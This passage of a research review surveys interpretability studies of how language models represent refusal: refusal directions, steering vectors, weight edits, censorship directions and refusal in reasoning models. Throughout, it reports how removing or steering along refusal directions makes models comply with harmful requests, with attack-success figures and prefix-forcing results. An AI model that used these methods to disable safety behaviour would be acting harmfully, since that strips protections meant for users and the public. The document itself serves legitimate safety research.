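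Wollschläger and colleagues made a stronger case for multiple directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They searched for refusal directions by optimisation and found cones of them. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. For example, a cone built from (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) contains (1.8, 0.6) but not (−1, 0), which would make the toy model refuse less. They also found refusal directions for which intervening on one leaves the other's representation in later layers unchanged, a stricter condition than being at right angles. The directions in the toy example would fail this condition, so the toy mechanism can't explain that result.

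Cones of refusal directions are compatible with a steering dimensionality of one, because one direction can be enough for control even if five would work. Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of directions that gives control, while Wollschläger and colleagues looked for all the directions that do.

### What a refusal vector acts on

To test whether different steering vectors act through the same parts of a model, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of steering through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated everything after the steering layer as a network of connections between components, kept the steered values on the most important connections, and reset the others to their unsteered values. Keeping between 8% and 11% of the connections preserved 85% of the vector's effect on the choice of next token.

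In Gemma and Llama, a difference-in-means vector and two vectors found by training had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. But their sets of important connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more when a smaller set was compared with a larger one. The connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random sets of twice the size carried less than 10%. The three vectors therefore seem to be different ways of activating one mechanism.

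Cheng and colleagues also tested attention scores and values separately, freezing each at its unsteered level while steering the rest of the model. An attention head's scores determine which earlier tokens it draws information from, and its values determine what information it passes on. In another test, the researchers removed the vector from the inputs to the MLPs so that it couldn't affect them directly. In the table, the vector pushes the models to answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, so higher harmful figures and lower harmless figures mean more effective steering.

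| Version | Harmful answered, Gemma | Harmful answered, Llama | Harmful answered, Qwen | Harmless answered, Gemma | Harmless answered, Llama | Harmless answered, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 80% | 85% | 83% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Attention scores frozen | 74% | 70% | 70% | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Attention values frozen | 6% | 25% | 33% | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| Direct effect on MLPs removed | 57% | 9% | 50% | 29% | 53% | 62% |

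Freezing the attention scores weakened steering by about 9% on average, while freezing the values weakened it by 64%. Steering mostly changes the information that attention heads pass on, and has little effect on which tokens they attend to. When Cheng and colleagues passed Gemma's steering vectors through the value matrices of one head and mapped the results to vocabulary tokens, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". One of the trained vectors had shown no recognisable meaning before this step.

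Ordinary refusals probably also depend on which tokens the attention heads attend to, because the early heads that Chu and colleagues identified help detect harmful words. A steering vector added in the middle of the network can bypass that detection. Tracing the vector's effects from that point on shows how a refusal signal becomes a refusal, but not how the model normally produces the signal.

Much of the vector is redundant. In Llama, Cheng and colleagues set all but 9 of the 3,072 entries of the difference-in-means vector to zero, and its success rate on one set of harmful requests fell by only about 5%. Deleting 40% of the entries at random also did little damage. Many different subsets of entries, including these nine, are therefore sufficient for steering, and the nine are not the only place where the model represents refusal.

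### Attention heads, MLPs and layers

Two of the weight-editing methods seem to locate refusal in different parts of the model. The strongest safety edits that Sun and colleagues made with Steer2Edit were to a few attention heads, mostly in later layers. The channels that Kasliwal and colleagues selected with C-ΔΘ are all in MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, these channels cluster in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer, with few in between.

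These results may not conflict. Kasliwal and colleagues scored only MLP outputs, so their method couldn't have selected an attention head. Steer2Edit covers both attention heads and MLP neurons. It favours components that write along the steering vector, while C-ΔΘ favours channels that affect the first token of the answer. An early channel that responds to the word "bomb" could strongly affect that token through later layers without writing anything along the refusal direction. Such a channel would score highly in C-ΔΘ and near zero in Steer2Edit. The two teams also used different models.

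The channels that C-ΔΘ selects for different categories of harm overlap heavily. On average, two categories share 57% of the channels selected for either one, compared with about 11% for two random selections of a fifth of the channels. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as evidence of a common refusal mechanism. However, some of these channels could instead affect how any answer opens. Selecting channels for an unrelated choice of opening, such as formal or casual, would help to separate the two explanations.

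Where a model encodes refusal also depends on how developers train it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, gave three base models safety training in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They then used activation patching with 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find which components most affected refusal.

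| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head in layer 30 | The MLP in layer 31 | Spread across MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Heads and MLPs about equally | MLPs | Heads and MLPs about equally |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs | MLPs | MLPs |

The dominant head in Llama worked against refusal, so a component can strongly affect refusal without storing it. The comparison between supervised fine-tuning with and without reasoning is the fairest, because both used the same 20,000 prompts. Preference optimisation used 11,179 pairs from a safety dataset, so its results could reflect the data as well as the method. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned all these models themselves, and the pattern may differ in models given a laboratory's full training.

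Patching whole layers had its largest effects in the late layers of all three models. This is partly due to the method, because replacing the residual stream near the end replaces most of what determines the answer. Llama's results after supervised fine-tuning are more informative. The effect was already positive at the first layer, fell to its lowest point at layer 12 and then rose, which roughly matches the early and late clusters that Kasliwal and colleagues found in the same architecture.

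In Gemma fine-tuned with reasoning, steering at layers 22 to 26, where the refusal direction was strongest relative to the activations, lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 points. Steering at the five layers with the largest patching effects lowered it by only 5.8 points. In Qwen after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. The best layers for adding a refusal signal are evidently not always those where patching has the largest effect. Middle layers can carry a signal that earlier components produced and later ones act on, so steering there can work well even if few of the important weights are nearby.

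### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could fail to refuse because it doesn't represent a request as harmful, or because it does but answers anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) distinguishes these possibilities by identifying a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the request as harmful. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' results on fine-tuning, in which models could still distinguish harmful requests after they had largely stopped refusing them.

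Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, similarly distinguishes detecting a topic from routing it to a response. Its evidence is mainly from political censorship in Chinese models, not from harmful requests. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused 18.8% of a similar set in Chinese. The model clearly had the relevant knowledge, so the language of the question must have affected how the model used it.

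Perfect accuracy can overstate what a classifier detects. Frank trained linear classifiers on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, and they separated the two groups perfectly in all nine main models. They were also perfect when Frank shuffled the labels, because 48 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions are easy to separate into any two groups. In a better test, Frank trained a classifier on five sensitive topics and applied it to a sixth. Accuracy was 94–100% at the best layer in eight models, compared with about 50% for shuffled labels.

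Removing the political direction had mixed results. In Qwen3-8B, 39% of the answers then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Only 1% were accurate. This direction seems to encode knowledge of the topic as well as the tendency to censor it, so removing it damaged both. Frank reports that removal worked cleanly in three other models, but the number of accurate answers there rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, which is too small a change to show much.

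In four of the five models that Frank compared, the political direction was almost at right angles to the direction for refusing harmful requests. Like the results of Wang and colleagues, this suggests that one model can have separate signals for different reasons to refuse. Such comparisons need enough data. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine similarity between the two directions fell from 0.83 with 8 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs, more than some steering studies use to compute a vector.

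Refusal is only one way a model can respond to a topic it detects. Qwen3-8B refused 25% of the sensitive questions in Chinese. The newer Qwen3.5-9B refused none, but its answers received the highest possible score for following the government's narrative. A fall in the refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped treating the topic differently.

### Why refusal becomes a single direction

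Safety training itself may explain why one direction controls so many refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the observation that refusals in training data often open with the same word. When a model learns to produce the first token of a refusal, the gradient with respect to its final activation is

$$g = Wp - w_r$$

Here $w_r$ is the vector for that token, $W$ contains the vectors for every token in the vocabulary, and $p$ lists the model's current probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, which pushes the activation towards $w_r$ and away from the vectors of tokens the model currently gives high probability. If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes the activations for all the harmful requests towards the same vector.

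Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. For a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give its strength along each main direction, it is

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Two directions with strengths of 3 and 1 have a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1, so one direction dominates. If both strengths are 3, the stable rank is 2. For a table that records the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. For 80 refusals, it is 1 if they all start with "I" and 16 if they use 16 different first tokens five times each.

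Labunets studied OLMo-2-1B, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Removing the difference-in-means direction had almost no effect on the base model, which rarely refused anyway. Removing it after supervised fine-tuning reduced refusals, and the reduction was larger after the later stages. Labunets also subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the finished model's activations on harmful ones. These differences had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3, close to those of the changes that a step of refusal training would produce.

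Labunets then varied the openings directly in a small experiment, training the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Each run stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the time. When the openings were more varied, the stable rank was higher and removing a single direction had less effect on refusals.

Varied wording is therefore an easy way to make refusals harder to remove, and Huang and colleagues found separately that varied safety data helps refusals survive fine-tuning. The evidence is still limited, because it comes from one small model and harmless questions. Labunets also didn't test removing several directions at once, which an attacker with access to the weights could try.

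### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so it can decide whether to refuse at any point in that chain, while an ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying with its first token. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the written reasoning affects whether a model refuses, using four open models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so the prompt alone doesn't always determine whether the model refuses.

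For some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning determined whether the model complied. When the researchers made a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs begin by "trying to figure out" how someone might commit identity theft, its answers averaged 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. When it began by noting that someone was asking about identity theft, the average was 0.00. A Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 1.00 and 0.13 with these openings. These cases aren't typical, because the researchers chose prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning.

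GPT-OSS-20B, trained to reason about safety policies, usually settled on an answer more gradually than the distilled models did. This could be because of its training or because it is larger.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from each model. All four complied more often with harmful requests, but the method was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and scores on reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. A single direction still affects refusal in these models, but it is harder to separate from their other abilities.

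Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues may support the same conclusion. The refusal directions in their reasoning-trained models differed more from those of the other two training methods than those two did from each other. In Llama and Qwen, the direction also grew gradually across layers instead of peaking in the middle. But a model trained to write short safety arguments is only loosely comparable to one trained to reason at length about mathematics and code.

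### Activations that no prompt can produce

Steering can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but researchers often want to know whether a user could trigger that behaviour with a prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost certainly produces activations that no prompt would produce. "Non-surjective" here means that prompts can't produce every possible activation.

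Intuitively, adding an arbitrary vector to a model's activation will almost never give a result that exactly matches an activation some prompt could produce. The model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on input length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts, and these produce finitely many activations in a continuous space.

Real steering vectors aren't arbitrary, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. The proof handles this by treating the model's weights as the random quantity:

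1. Take two different prompts, and define a function of the weights that gives the squared distance between the steered activation on one prompt and the natural activation on the other.
2. For networks built from suitably smooth functions, this distance is analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random point has no chance of hitting it.
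3. Construct one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero. This rules out zero everywhere.
4. Conclude that randomly initialised weights have probability zero of producing a match. Earlier work on unsteered activations supports extending this to models after ordinary training.

For a single weight $w$, the distance might be $(w - 2)^2$, which is zero only when $w$ is exactly 2. A number drawn from a bell curve has probability zero of being exactly 2. Mishra and colleagues also prove that if a vector is chosen to produce a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

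An exact match is a very strict requirement. Two different prompts almost surely never share an activation either, even if one is a trivial rewording of the other. A steering vector a billionth as long as usual would also satisfy the theorem, without changing anything a user could notice. The distance between steered activations and natural ones is what matters, and Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of approximate matches to future work. The proof also assumes unlimited numerical precision, which computers don't have.

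The distance tests used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and vectors for suppressing refusal and for an "evil" persona. An algorithm that tries every token in turn recovered the original prompts exactly from natural activations, but failed at the first token of every steered prompt. That failure isn't surprising, since the activation at the first position depends only on the first token and can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A more informative result is that the tokens whose natural activations were closest to the steered ones usually spelled out the original prompt, which still produced the unsteered behaviour.

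The researchers also placed up to 64 examples of harmful questions with harmful answers before a request. In Llama-3.2-1B, 32 or more examples often overcame the model's refusals, but adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. A prompt and a steering vector can therefore produce similar behaviour through different activations. This limits the theorem's importance for safety, because an attacker needs only the behaviour, not particular activations.

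A model's resistance to steering can also differ from its resistance to prompts. When Mishra and colleagues forced Llama-3-8B to begin its answers with "Here", it complied with 92.8% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% under steering. A version trained to resist attacks on its activations complied with none when forced to start with "Here", but with 91.0% under steering. A successful steering attack matters if the attacker can run the model's code, but it is weak evidence that someone who can only type prompts would succeed.

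Interventions can show that a direction controls refusal, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Later layers might respond to an unfamiliar activation in a way they never respond to a real request. Evidence from natural activations helps support the claim of normal use. This evidence includes patching results and the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, which is present without any intervention.

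Weight edits have the same problem as steering when the aim is to understand the original model. If a developer stores a steering vector in a bias, the edited model computes exactly the same activations as a steered one, and the original model can't produce them from any prompt. The proof doesn't cover weight edits in general, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect the activations from a changed matrix to exactly match ones the original model can produce.

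The edited model does not have this problem, because every activation it computes comes from a prompt and ordinary testing covers what its users will encounter. The same is true of a steered model if the developer tests it with steering switched on. Fine-tuning may have one advantage, because it can adjust later layers to work with the altered activations, whereas steering leaves those layers unchanged. But changing those layers also makes the model less informative about how the original refused.
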